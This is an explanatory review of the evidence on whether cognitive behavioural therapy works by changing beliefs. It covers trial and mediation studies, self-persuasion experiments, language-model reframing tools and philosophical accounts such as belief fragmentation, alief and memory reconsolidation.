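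By week 26, its effect had grown to about 0.9 points, or 0.27 of a standard deviation, nearly the same as that of behavioural activation. Most participants had hardly opened the app for months, so the researchers think they had learned a skill they could use without it. Learning two skills was also slightly better than learning one by then, by 0.08 of a standard deviation across all the pairings.

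This is the best evidence so far that teaching people to argue with their own thoughts does them some good. But the trial reported outcomes for depression, anxiety, sleep and wellbeing, so it can't show whether participants' beliefs changed, or whether such a change made them feel better. Most participants were also only mildly unhappy, and may have had few beliefs as entrenched as Ruth's.

Restructuring may matter more for some problems than for others. *Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Insomnia*, a 2024 component meta-analysis, found that restructuring was among the most useful parts of treatment and raised the odds of remission by about two thirds. One possible reason is that people with insomnia often hold specific beliefs they can check the next day, such as "If I sleep badly I won't be able to work tomorrow".

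The evidence for chronic fatigue is less certain. *Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* estimates that restructuring improved fatigue by 4.4 points, but the plausible range just reaches zero. The estimated benefit of goal setting was twice as large. Psychoeducation, in which patients learn about their condition, may have made fatigue worse.

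### Which changes first?

Some early studies of whether beliefs change before symptoms favoured the cognitive model. In a 1981 study of 35 depressed patients, Rush and colleagues found that changes in thinking predicted lower depression later among those who received CBT, but not among those on an antidepressant. Tang and DeRubeis found that changes in patients' thinking preceded improvements in the following sessions. Røssberg and colleagues describe both results, but add that most studies in this area were too small, lacked a comparison group or didn't measure beliefs before symptoms changed. In a 2015 review, Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues described the relation between cognitive techniques, belief change and symptom change as complicated.

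The meta-analysis by Cristea and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that CBT has a special effect on beliefs. Dysfunctional thinking improved about as much with other psychotherapies or medication as with CBT, although only four trials compared CBT with medication. Antidepressants don't give patients evidence against their beliefs, so if people on medication come to think better of themselves, the most likely explanation is that their mood improved first.

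The one exception was the Dysfunctional Attitude Scale, on which CBT did somewhat better than other psychotherapies. This questionnaire asks people how far they agree with rigid rules such as "If I fail at my work, then I am a failure as a person", which are close to the beliefs CBT therapists question. CBT may therefore have an advantage in changing the beliefs it targets, one that doesn't show up on broader measures, but the difference was small and many of the trials were of poor quality.

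A-Tjak and colleagues used a version of the same scale to compare CBT with acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT). ACT therapists teach people to notice a thought and let it be, without trying to decide whether it is true. Of 82 patients with major depression, 38 received CBT and 44 received ACT. The two treatments worked about equally well, and dysfunctional attitude scores fell by almost the same amount, from 61 to 47 with CBT and from 63 to 50 with ACT.

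In both groups, patients whose attitudes improved more over a stretch of treatment were less depressed at its end, even after the researchers adjusted for how depressed they had been at the start. The researchers conclude that belief change was a mediator in both therapies, but their analysis doesn't quite establish that attitudes changed before mood. They used the change in attitudes between, for example, sessions 1 and 6 to predict depression at session 6, so a patient's mood could have improved at session 3 and her attitudes at session 5. Several of their statistical models also fitted the data poorly.

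In the trial's CBT group, average attitude scores had already fallen by six points at session 6, when therapists were still working on activity and social skills and hadn't begun to dispute thoughts. The figure is rough because not everyone completed the questionnaire at that session, but the early fall is what Hofmann would have expected.

Diedrich, Sckopke and colleagues (2016) support the causal claim more directly in *Change in obsessive beliefs as predictor and mediator of symptom change*. They measured beliefs, such as the belief that one must control one's thoughts, in 71 hospital patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients whose beliefs changed more in the first six weeks had milder symptoms when they left hospital, and belief change statistically accounted for part of the improvement over time.

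Timing is a problem here too. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were on arrival, but not for how much they had already improved by week six. On average, almost two thirds of the total improvement in symptoms had happened by then, compared with less than half of the change in beliefs. Patients who got better early may have changed their beliefs as a result. The study also had no control group, most patients were taking antidepressants, and the treatment consisted mainly of exposure to what they feared.

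In a small Korean study, symptoms seemed to change before beliefs. Yun, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the sleep tunnel*, followed 29 people, mostly in their sixties and older, after a one-hour public lecture on insomnia. Their sleep had improved after two weeks, but their beliefs about sleep did not clearly change until four weeks. This is the reverse of the order we would expect if changes in belief caused the improvement, but it is only weak evidence because the sample was small and there was no control group.

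### Improvement without a change of mind

Some patients recover while keeping a belief that therapists thought was holding them back. *Is Cognitive Change Necessary to Alleviate Symptoms* (Maroti and Johansson, 2021) describes a 1997 trial in which Deale and colleagues compared CBT with relaxation training for people with chronic fatigue syndrome. CBT did better, and 70% of those who completed it had a good outcome. Yet patients remained as convinced as before that their illness was physical, and this conviction did not predict who would improve.

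When Deale and colleagues returned to the data in 1998, they found that beliefs about avoiding activity had changed with CBT, and that this change was associated with a good outcome. Someone can go on thinking that a virus caused her fatigue while giving up the idea that a short walk will make her worse. The trial therefore shows that patients can improve without changing their minds about the cause of an illness, but not that they can improve without changing any of their beliefs.

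The results of a study of fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, are harder to explain this way. Hedman-Lagerlöf and colleagues found that patients who did well in treatment avoided less, worried less and reacted less to their own thoughts, but only the reduction in avoidance came before the reduction in pain. For irritable bowel syndrome, by contrast, Maroti and Johansson note that beliefs mediated improvement in four of five studies. One answer seems unlikely to hold for every condition.

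### Are therapists arguing with the right beliefs?

All these studies assume that patients can report the beliefs that trouble them, which Leder doubts. He accepts that CBT works, but argues that many of the thoughts patients identify in therapy are confabulations, explanations that people make up without realising it.

Leder argues that a thought can make sense of a feeling without having caused it, and that the therapist has no way to check whether it did. The client doesn't notice most of her automatic thoughts, so the therapist asks what was going through her mind. If she doesn't know, Judith Beck's manual suggests asking her to guess or offering her a choice of possible thoughts. The client then looks for a thought that would make sense of how she felt. A client who is sad at home on a Saturday might tell a CBT therapist that she believes she'll always be alone. Leder suggests that with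 a Freudian she might have found repressed anger about losing a parent's affection, and that this would have seemed just as convincing.

There is good evidence that people misjudge the causes of their own behaviour. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. Leder also relies on experiments in which slight cues, such as a clean room, seemed to alter people's moral judgments without their knowledge. Later research has weakened this part of his case. In 2014, for example, Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated a cleanliness experiment with more people and found no effect.

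Even the stocking study supports a narrower conclusion than Leder's. The shoppers knew which pair they preferred and were wrong only about why they chose it. Similarly, Ruth may be right that she thought "He can see I'm not up to this job" and wrong that the thought caused her shame. Leder accepts that people can identify explicit, repetitive thoughts, as obsessive thoughts often are.

His criticism therefore applies to some CBT methods more than others. It is most damaging to the downward arrow, which may create the belief it is meant to uncover. It is less of a problem when a client writes down a thought as soon as she has it. It hardly affects a behavioural experiment like Ruth's, because she didn't have to explain a past feeling to predict how her director would react to a question.

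Leder points out that questionnaires don't answer his objection. A client who agrees with "I am a failure" on a form may be describing how she feels, and answers to one common questionnaire about core beliefs are only moderately stable from one occasion to the next. Asking patients why they recovered doesn't help either. Malkomsen, Røssberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Synergistic Process of Improvement in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Major Depression*, interviewed ten people who had received CBT, and all of them mentioned the relationship with the therapist, the techniques and greater insight. These are sincere reports about causes, but people often get such reports wrong.

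If Leder is right, Ruth first came to believe "I'm incompetent" when her therapist's questions led her to it. She would still believe it now, and evidence could still lower her confidence in it. But the assumption that this belief had been making her miserable all along would be false. Leder allows that questioning such thoughts may help anyway, by giving people a better way to understand their lives. That would still be a kind of persuasion, though it wouldn't correct an old mistake.

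### What this means for argument

Depressed people can recover without being argued out of their beliefs. Behavioural activation, acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) and medication all help people without such argument, and patients' beliefs often improve along with their mood. CBT's recovery rates therefore don't prove that reasoning changes minds.

But these trials don't show that reasoning fails to change minds. Most of them measured how people felt, and someone can correct a false belief and remain depressed. Those that did measure beliefs mostly used general questionnaires, which can't show what happened to the particular belief that a therapist and client examined. The finding that beliefs change during behavioural activation is also ambiguous. The man who went swimming may think better of his prospects because he is in a better mood, or because he noticed that his prediction was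 wrong, which would be a response to evidence even though nobody argued with him.

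## Does it help to build the counter-argument oneself?

CBT therapists ask questions partly because they expect a client's own reasons to persuade her more than the therapist's would. Blaise Pascal made the same point in the seventeenth century, when he wrote that people are usually better persuaded by reasons they have found themselves than by reasons that occurred to others. Psychologists call this self-persuasion and have tested it since the 1950s, though mostly on opinions that mattered little to the people who held them.

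### Why it might work

Memory is one possible explanation. People remember material they have produced better than material they have read. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) examined this advantage across 310 experiments. If Ruth works out for herself that her director marks up everybody's drafts, she is more likely to think of it the next time he returns one.

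People may also resist their own arguments less than other people's. Müller, van Someren and colleagues (2017) point out in *Helping made easy* that someone who hears an argument usually notices that another person is trying to persuade them, and may resist to protect their freedom to choose. People correct for outside influence when they detect it, but influence from their own thoughts is much harder to detect.

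Self-made arguments may also suit the person better, because people tend to come up with the reasons they find most compelling. Ruth, for example, remembered that Dan's report had come back with just as many comments, which her therapist couldn't have known. A client who practises finding evidence may also learn a skill she can use on other thoughts, although an experiment on a single topic can't test this.

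Other explanations have less to do with the quality of the reasons and don't involve responding to evidence. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so someone who hears herself making a case may conclude that she believes it. Or, having said something she didn't believe, she might change her opinion to reduce cognitive dissonance.

### Arguing for the other side

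Irving Janis and Bert King ran the classic experiment in 1954. According to PsyBlog's *How To Encourage People To Change Their Own Minds*, one participant gave a talk while two others listened, and then one of the listeners gave a talk on a different topic, so the researchers could compare the effect of making a case with the effect of hearing it. Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959) reports that, in this study and a follow-up, people who had to improvise a speech against their own view moved further towards the view in the speech than people who only listened or who read out a prepared text.

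Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments. Festinger and Carlsmith favoured explaining the change by dissonance between what the speakers said and what they believed. The speeches alone can't show which explanation is right, because the speakers both invented arguments and said them aloud.

Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, left out the speech. He asked 50 students whether a college education should be general or prepare people for a particular career, then told each student which side to defend in an essay. Before writing, they judged whether ten short arguments, five for each side, were valid.

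Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments for it and rejected those against it. Among these students, the supporters of general and specialised education were about 8 points apart on an index from minus 10 to plus 10. Among students who expected to argue against their own view, the gap was 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Their final opinions also leaned towards the side they expected to defend, by about 2.7 points on a 20-point scale, although nobody wrote the essay.

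So part of the benefit may come before a person has built any argument, because agreeing to make the opposing case seems to lead people to judge it more fairly. Ruth may have benefited in the same way when she agreed to fill in a row headed "Evidence against", though she cared far more about her competence than most students care about the purpose of college.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested an instruction to consider the opposite possibility in two experiments. In the first, people with firm views on capital punishment evaluated research on whether it deters murder. The researchers told some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. In the second experiment, people tested an impression of someone's personality,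 a task in which they tend to look for evidence that confirms the impression.

Across the two experiments, with 150 people in total, Lord and colleagues found that considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair did. This may be because most people think they are already being fair, and they don't learn what to do differently from being told to be fair. Much as a therapist does, the researchers only asked the question and left participants to work out the answer. Participants handled new evidence better as a result, but people can weigh a new study fairly and still keep a long-held belief.

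### Writing reasons and reading them

Müller and colleagues later compared writing arguments with reading them. They approached 150 students sitting alone in a university canteen. Some students wrote two or ten arguments for helping others. Others read two or ten of the best arguments from an earlier experiment, and a control group did neither. Then a young woman secretly working with the researchers asked each student to comment on her eight-page essay.

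| What the students did first | Share who agreed to help |
|---|---|
| Neither wrote nor read arguments | 37% |
| Read two arguments | 30% |
| Read ten arguments | 60% |
| Wrote two arguments | 90% |
| Wrote ten arguments | 33% |

Writing two arguments worked best by a wide margin, but writing ten was no better than writing none. An earlier experiment with 60 students found the same pattern for writing. But each group had only 30 students, so the size of the effect is doubtful. It would be surprising if writing two sentences made people more than twice as likely to help a stranger. Almost everyone already believes it is good to help, so the students may simply have been reminding themselves of that.

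Supplied arguments did better in a larger field experiment. Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues (2020), in *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing*, tested signs at a Dutch zoo where visitors walk among squirrel monkeys and must not lure them. At different times, visitors passed signs with three reasons for the rule, a sign asking why they shouldn't lure the monkeys, both, or neither. Of the 2,264 visitors, 17% of those who saw no extra signs broke the rule, compared with 7% of those who saw only the reasons and the same share of those who saw only the question. Combining the two worked less well than either alone, with 11% breaking the rule.

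The researchers also asked 350 visitors to rate the rule's importance from 1 to 7. The average was 5.63 without extra signs, 5.85 with the reasons and 6.05 with the question. Only the question produced a reliably higher rating than no extra signs, but the difference between the question and the reasons could have been chance. Producing reasons may therefore strengthen belief slightly more than reading them, but no such advantage showed in behaviour.

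*Examining Causal Components and a Mediating Process Underlying Self-Generated Health Arguments* (2013) describes two experiments in which people wrote or read arguments about exercise or giving up smoking. The researchers concluded that people favoured self-generated arguments because the content matched their own health concerns, not because they had written it themselves. If so, someone else's argument should work just as well when it addresses the same concerns.

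People can also come up with counter-arguments that don't appeal to their own values. The Institute for Public Relations summarises research in which people imagined themselves as someone with opposing views before arguing against their own position. This could make them less likely to change their minds, because their arguments appealed to the other person's values. A therapist who asks Ruth what a supremely confident colleague would think of the eleven comments might have the same problem.

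The intended audience also matters. In four studies, Briñol, McCaslin and Petty (2012), in *Self-Generated Persuasion*, found that people arguing against their own view convinced themselves more when they aimed the arguments at themselves than at another person. When they argued for something they already believed, aiming the arguments at another person convinced them more. The researchers suggest that people put more effort into persuading whichever audience they expect to be harder to convince. This suits CBT, because Ruth has to convince herself.

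### When reasons are hard to find

Asking people for more counter-arguments can make them surer of their original belief. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker showed this in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) with hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was likely all along. In their second experiment, 79 students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The researchers then told most of them who had won, naming the British to some and the Gurkhas to others.

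Students who didn't learn the outcome gave whichever side they were asked about a 48% chance of winning, on average. Those who learned it said they would have given the winner 58%. Among students who first listed two ways the other side could have won, the figure was 54%, which was not reliably lower. But among those asked for ten, it rose to 68%.

This last group had listed nearly nine ways on average, so they had far more reasons to think the war could have gone differently. But they had also found the task hard, and Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that there weren't many such reasons. Students who found the task harder judged the outcome more inevitable.

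Schwarz (2007) notes that most theories of judgment would instead predict that more reasons produce more confidence. In an experiment he and others published in 1991, people who recalled twelve times they had been assertive rated themselves *less* assertive than people who recalled six. The pattern reversed when they could blame the difficulty of recall on music playing in the background. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a follow-up about a football game and the 2000 American presidential election, the backfire also disappeared when participants blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

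A depressed client could make the same mistake. Suppose a therapist asks Ruth for as much evidence of her competence as she can think of. She finds three things quickly, struggles over a fourth, and decides that a competent person would have filled a page. This example goes some way beyond the experiments, in which students judged a war they had no stake in. But it suggests that therapists should ask for a few good reasons instead of a long list, and explain that depression makes successes hard to recall. The positive data log also reduces the risk, because the client collects observations over weeks and the therapist can point out ones she has missed.

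### Questioning in therapy

The main evidence from actual therapy is the depression study that Padesky cites, by Braun and colleagues (2015). Observers rated how much Socratic questioning therapists used with 55 patients in each of the first three sessions. Questioning one standard deviation above the usual level for a patient predicted a fall of about 1.5 points by the next session on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 63.

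Because the researchers compared each patient's sessions with one another, they could rule out that therapists questioned the more promising patients more. But therapists may still have asked more questions on days when a patient was already thinking more clearly. *Cognitive Bias and Medication Use Moderate the Relation of Socratic Questioning* (Vittorio, Braun and colleagues, 2021) later reported that the link was stronger among pessimistic patients and those not taking medication, but the effects were small. *Using Socratic Questioning to promote cognitive change and achieve depressive symptom reduction* (Vittorio, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that changes in thinking explain the link.

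None of these researchers assigned some therapists to ask and others to tell. Huibers, Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues (2021), in *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy*, describe the nearest thing to such an experiment. In that older study, attempts to change patients' thinking reduced negative thoughts and depression more than attempts to explore it. This raises a difficulty for Padesky's preference for guided discovery, because it suggests that exploring a thought isn't enough if nobody tests it. But it doesn't count directly against her method, which includes asking how the evidence fits the original belief.

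Teaching a client to question her own thoughts might also help without changing her deeper beliefs. Adler, Strunk and Fazio (2014), in *What Changes in Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, tested 44 depressed patients before and after 16 weeks of treatment. They assessed patients' skill from their responses to negative thoughts in imagined situations, and measured their beliefs with a questionnaire and a reaction-time test. Patients' skill and the attitudes they reported on the questionnaire improved, but their scores on the reaction-time test didn't change. Depression fell more in patients who improved more in either skill or reported attitudes.

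These results fit the compensatory-skills model, in which patients learn to answer the old belief without losing it. But recovery correlated with both patients' skills and the beliefs they reported, and the study can't show whether either changed before the depression lifted.

### Help from a language model

Software can now help people build a counter-argument. In an early case, Sharma and colleagues (2024) put a tool based on a language model on the website of the charity Mental Health America. Users typed in a negative thought and the situation behind it. The model suggested thinking errors that might apply and several other ways of seeing the situation, and users could choose one, edit it or write their own. Of 15,531 participants, 67% reported that their negative emotion had become less intense, and 65% said the tool had helped them overcome the thought. These figures don't show how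 well people would have done without the tool, or whether alternatives they wrote themselves worked better than ones they accepted from the model.

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, tested what such a tool should write. They asked 389 adults in China, mostly students, to imagine a setback such as an unanswered message or a request to revise their work. Participants rated how believable a negative thought about it was, read one short text, and rated the thought again. A language model had drafted the texts and the researchers had edited them. The figures below are averages on scales from 1 to 7:

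| Type of text | Fall in belief | Fall in distress | How preachy or pressuring it felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 0.29 | 0.25 | 3.00 |
| Sympathy | 0.58 | 0.74 | 2.67 |
| Socratic questions | 0.77 | 0.51 | 3.41 |
| Sympathy, then questions | 1.00 | 0.83 | 2.84 |

Questions weakened the thought more than sympathy did, while sympathy brought more relief. This is further evidence that feeling better and changing one's mind don't always go together. Questions also felt the most pressuring, although self-persuasion is supposed to avoid resistance. One likely reason is that people reading a fixed text can't answer a question and get a reply, so a string of questions may come across as criticism. Putting sympathy before the questions removed most of the pressure.

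The trial doesn't show that building the argument oneself lowers belief, because participants wrote their own balanced thought only after the second rating. The falls in belief in the table therefore came from reading a text, though some people may have answered its questions in their heads. Independent coders rated the quality of the written thoughts higher when participants had read sympathy followed by questions (an average of 2.3 out of 3) than when they had read neutral information (1.4). So outside help can improve the arguments people make for themselves, at least in a single sitting and about an imaginary setback.

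In *The Art of Socratic Inquiry*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that their training method made models question users more often and in more depth in live conversation, where they would otherwise mostly offer comfort. This improves the conversation, but it may or may not change anyone's beliefs.

### When someone else supplies the argument

Arguments from other people can work well too. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, reports that corrections to misinformation had large effects (more than one standard deviation), even though the audience hadn't constructed the corrections themselves. The corrections worked less well when people had first come up with reasons to support the misinformation. The same thing seemed to happen to the firefighter students, who held on to more of their theory if they had written down an explanation for it.

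Self-persuasion can therefore entrench a belief as well as weaken it. Ruth has spent years producing reasons to think she is incompetent, and she fitted them to her own experience. A correction from someone else has to compete with all of them.

The success of corrections is compatible with the self-persuasion experiments because the two kinds of study make different comparisons. Most debunking studies compare a supplied argument with no argument, so they show whether a supplied argument can change a belief at all. The canteen and zoo experiments tested whether people's own arguments work better than someone else's, with mixed results. Braun and colleagues measured whether patients improve after sessions with more questioning, which depends on much besides who thought of the argument. None of these studies compared a client's own case against a long-held belief with an equally well-fitted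 case from a therapist.

Whether to present the counter-argument or ask the person to build it probably depends on who has the evidence. Someone who thinks the moon landings were staged may know less about spaceflight than an engineer or a language model could tell them, and even a single written message can lower belief in a conspiracy theory. But much of the evidence about Ruth's competence is in her own memory, so her therapist would have to ask for it even if being told were just as persuasive.

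## Why can someone accept an argument and still feel the old belief?

CBT clients often say they know a belief isn't true but it still feels true. In *What changes in cognitive therapy?*, Dowd describes a man who had grown up almost entirely among boys and thought women were fickle creatures who toyed with men's emotions. After many sessions he understood that women had the same hopes and fears as he did, but he couldn't feel it until he had spent time with women instead of just talking about them with his therapist.

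Some of these reports are easy to explain. After her thought record, Ruth still half believed that her director thought badly of her, so it isn't surprising if the thought still felt partly true. It is puzzling, though, when someone sincerely rejects a belief, for good reasons, and goes on thinking and acting as if it were true.

### Beliefs in separate fragments

The philosopher Grodniewicz explains such cases by fragmentation, the view that people store their beliefs in separate groups, which may conflict and are active in different situations. His argument that cognitive restructuring can have only limited effects goes roughly like this:

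1. Cognitive restructuring assumes that a person's beliefs form one connected, consistent set, so that someone who corrects one belief will also correct any others that conflict with it.
2. In fact, people's beliefs are fragmented. A person can hold contradictory beliefs in different fragments, and only some fragments are active at any one time.
3. People hold copies of a core belief in many fragments.
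4. Examining evidence in therapy changes only the copies in the fragments that are active there.
5. The old belief therefore survives in other fragments, and still guides the person in situations that activate them.

The first premise fairly represents the views of at least some CBT theorists. Hofmann and Asmundson wrote in 2008 that patients who disprove predictions based on their beliefs are "forced to revise their belief system". Disproving a prediction would force this revision only if people noticed and resolved the contradictions among their beliefs.

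People can hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different beliefs on different occasions, so for some time he didn't notice that they couldn't all be true. People may also be able to use a belief for one purpose but not another. Someone who saw *The Sound of Music* years ago may be unable to name the youngest von Trapp child, yet answer confidently when asked whether it was Gretl. Grodniewicz adds that nobody could keep all their beliefs consistent, because there are too many to compare. He therefore regards this fragmentation of belief as normal rather than a symptom of mental illness.

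He takes the third premise from the philosophers Bendaña and Mandelbaum. A child who learns the same lesson over many years, in different situations, may store copies of it in many fragments. This would explain why a core belief affects so many parts of someone's life, and why it is so hard to revise in every fragment.

Grodniewicz illustrates the argument with John, a fictional client based on several real cases. John grew up with alcoholic parents who were unpredictable and often aggressive, and he believes he must always be on guard or other people will hurt him. In therapy, and when he writes in his journal at home, he can see that his partner Jill is loving and reliable. He tells his therapist with full conviction that he doesn't have to be on guard with Jill. But when they have a minor quarrel, he thinks "She's just like the others" and regrets having opened up to her. He is also tense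 when they are intimate, and imagines the relationship ending as badly as his earlier ones did.

Grodniewicz thinks it more plausible that John holds both the old belief and the new one, and is telling his therapist the truth, than that he hasn't really changed his mind. He also thinks this view is kinder to John, who already finds it hard to trust his own reactions and might trust them even less if his therapist doubted what he said he believed.

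### Does the argument hold?

Lewis corrected his beliefs as soon as he noticed that they conflicted, but John's contradiction persists even though he has noticed it and discusses it with his therapist. Fragmentation alone therefore doesn't explain John's case. The argument also needs the premise about copies, which Grodniewicz supports mainly by showing that it fits what therapists already say about core beliefs.

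John's behaviour could also have a simpler explanation. When Jill raises her voice, he gets some weak evidence that she might hurt him, and fear may lead him to give it too much weight. His trust in her could fall during the quarrel and recover before the next session, even if he has no second copy of the old belief.

Grodniewicz considers the objection that clients also examine their beliefs outside the therapist's office. Clients who do more homework tend to get better results, which is what he would expect if homework let them revise a belief in more fragments. Clients who are already improving may also find homework easier to do. But he argues that homework can't reach all the fragments. A client can fill in a thought record during a lunch break, or even on the train to a stressful meeting, but can hardly do so in the middle of an exam or an argument with a spouse. Strong emotion leaves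 people without the mental resources to revise a belief. If John broke off the quarrel to think, he would calm down and no longer be in the situation where the old belief takes over.

This last step seems too strict. Ten minutes after a quarrel, John may be calm enough to think but still upset enough for the old belief to be active. Grodniewicz himself cites a suggestion that people may need to be moderately distressed to change their thinking.

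Grodniewicz's theory is also hard to test because he doesn't specify precisely which situations activate which fragments. Whether or not therapy helps John in quarrels, the theory can explain the result by saying that therapy did or didn't reach the relevant fragment. A stricter test would be to have clients rate their conviction by phone during upsetting moments as well as in sessions. Grodniewicz would expect restructuring to lower the ratings clients give when calm far more than those they give when upset. If he is right, the ratings therapists normally collect make belief change look more complete than it is.

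Grodniewicz says that he is giving theoretical reasons for doubt, not measuring how often restructuring fails. His empirical doubts come from trials such as Jacobson's, which didn't test whether a revised belief carried over from the therapy session to a later quarrel. His argument makes it reasonable to expect that the change will often be local, but we can't use it to estimate how local.

### What might happen to the old belief

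Huibers and colleagues summarise three models of how CBT changes thinking, which the psychologists Barber and DeRubeis proposed in 1989. In the accommodation model, therapy changes the old belief itself. In the activation-deactivation model, therapy temporarily deactivates the belief, so the person remains as vulnerable to another depression as before. In the compensatory-skills model, the belief stays the same, but the person learns to deal with the thoughts it produces.

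Huibers and colleagues consider the evidence for all three accounts weak and mostly indirect. They cite a study in which CBT changed deeper beliefs more than antidepressants did, which fits rewriting. But the unchanged reaction-time scores in Adler and colleagues' study fit compensation better. Judith Beck's textbook describes a client called Sally in terms closer to deactivation. When Sally is depressed, she believes she is incompetent, but most of the rest of the time she believes she is reasonably competent. Grodniewicz finds this compatible with fragmentation, but he wonders how a therapist could make sure the right belief stays active.

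In *Understanding cognitive behaviour therapy*, Brewin (2006) proposes that people have several memories and images of themselves, which compete to be retrieved. On this retrieval competition account, CBT doesn't directly change the negative ones, but helps more positive ones win. When Ruth's director sends back another report, her memory of their friendly talk about the lease would have to come to mind more readily than that of her worst mistake. If so, a new memory should help most when it is vivid, well rehearsed and similar to the situation in which she will need it.

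The philosopher Tamar Gendler argues that a reaction that persists against a person's better judgment need not be a belief. In a 2008 paper she introduced the term "alief" for an automatic pattern of linked images, feelings and urges to act, which a situation can set off whatever the person believes. In one of her examples, visitors tremble on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon even though they are sure it will hold them. More evidence that the glass is strong wouldn't help, because they already believe it is. Alief could explain why John is tense when he is close to Jill. It is a less natural explanation for "She's just like the others", because that is a claim about her that could be true or false.

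In the 1990s, the psychologists John Teasdale and Philip Barnard distinguished two kinds of meaning. Propositional meaning is what a sentence such as "I am a failure" states, and it can be true or false. Implicational meaning is an overall sense of a situation that no single sentence captures. It draws on tone of voice, posture and bodily feelings as well as ideas, and in their theory it is the only kind that directly produces emotion. Dowd makes a similar distinction between "cold" thoughts and "hot" ones, which involve an emotional judgment. He argues that people learn many of the rules behind their hot thoughts without words, often early in life, which makes those rules hard even to discuss.

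These accounts lead to different predictions about what will happen when Ruth's next report comes back covered in comments:

| Account | What we should expect |
|---|---|
| Accommodation | She doesn't conclude that she is incompetent, even in a bad week. |
| Activation-deactivation | She copes well for now, but believes she is incompetent as firmly as ever if she becomes depressed again. |
| Compensatory skills | The old thought comes to mind, and she answers it unless she is too tired or upset. |
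| Retrieval competition | Her reaction depends on whether a good or a bad memory of her work comes to mind more easily. |
| Fragmentation | She sincerely believes she is incompetent at her desk, and sincerely denies it in therapy. |
| Alief | She feels dread, but would deny being incompetent even at that moment. |
| Two kinds of meaning | She rejects the sentence "I'm incompetent" but has a sense of having been found out, which a new image or a change of posture might relieve better than more evidence. |

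Several of these explanations could be true of the same person, and most could explain why Ruth is confident in therapy and anxious at work. Asking her what she believes while she is reading the comments would help distinguish fragmentation from alief. To distinguish accommodation from deactivation, researchers would have to wait for a serious setback, which may be one reason the evidence is so thin.

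### Reactivate, contradict, rewrite

Some therapists think they can remove an old emotional belief instead of helping a new belief outcompete it. They base this on memory reconsolidation, the process by which the brain stores a memory again after recalling it.

The idea became prominent through research on rats. In an experiment published in 2000, Nader and colleagues taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with an electric shock. Up to two weeks later, they played the tone without a shock and immediately injected some of the rats with a drug that blocks protein production. The drug went into the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. In later tests, the rats given the drug no longer showed fear of the tone, while rats injected with salt water still did. The usual explanation is that recalling a memory makes it unstable for a few hours, and that the brain needs new proteins to store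 it again.

In extinction, by contrast, an animal hears the tone many times without a shock until it stops reacting. Extinction seems to create a second memory that competes with the first, so the fear can return after time passes or when the animal hears the tone somewhere new.

Lane, Ryan and colleagues (2015), in *Memory reconsolidation, emotional arousal, and the process of change in psychotherapy*, propose that effective therapies of all kinds work through reconsolidation. A patient first recalls an old memory together with its emotion. While the memory is unstable, she has a new emotional experience that doesn't fit it, such as feeling safe or accepted, and the brain stores the new experience as part of the old memory. She then practises the new response in many situations.

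In their model, a distressing situation triggers the emotion and the negative thought at the same time, so the thought doesn't cause the emotion. They conclude that correcting the thought won't be enough unless the person also has a new emotional experience. They also warn that homework can do harm, because a client who seeks out an upsetting situation and reacts in the old way may strengthen the old memory. They acknowledge that these clinical implications are untested.

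They cite an experiment by Hupbach and colleagues as evidence that human memories can be updated. People learned one set of objects and, two days later, a second set. The researchers reminded some of them of the first session before they learned the second set, and these people later misremembered many objects from the second set as part of the first. Those who got no reminder made almost no such mistakes. But memory for a list of objects is very different from a fear that someone has had since childhood.

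In *Erasing Problematic Emotional Learnings*, the psychotherapist Bruce Ecker makes the stronger claim that reconsolidation can lead to "erasure", meaning that what the person learned permanently stops affecting their behaviour or state of mind. Scott Alexander describes the method in *Mental Mountains* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), using a case from a book Ecker wrote with two colleagues.

A man called Richard was afraid to speak up in meetings, even when he had good ideas. His father had talked at length about everything, and everyone had hated him for it. His therapist suspected that Richard had learned as a boy that people hate those who talk. Richard agreed that his fear was connected with his father, but he felt as anxious as before.

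The therapist then asked Richard to experience the old belief more fully instead of disputing it. He wrote the reasoning on an index card (everyone hated his father for talking, so people would hate Richard if he talked too) and read it every day, letting it feel convincing. Next they looked for an experience that contradicted it. Richard remembered keeping quiet about an idea at a meeting, then hearing a colleague suggest the same thing and receive warm praise. Finally, he held his fear of speaking and the memory of the meeting in mind together while the therapist described them side by side.

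According to the book, the treatment worked. Alexander mocks this neat ending by joking that Richard's colleagues all applauded and became psychotherapists that day. One success reported by a method's inventors is weak evidence that the method works, and we can't tell whether Richard would have improved just as much from speaking at a few meetings alone.

Richard's method is still a kind of argument, because his colleague's success is evidence against his prediction. But he considers it while afraid, whereas most clients are fairly calm when they consider theirs. Alexander pictures the mind as a landscape of valleys separated by mountains, where news from one valley rarely reaches the next. Richard already had the evidence he needed, but it had never reached the part of his mind that produced the fear.

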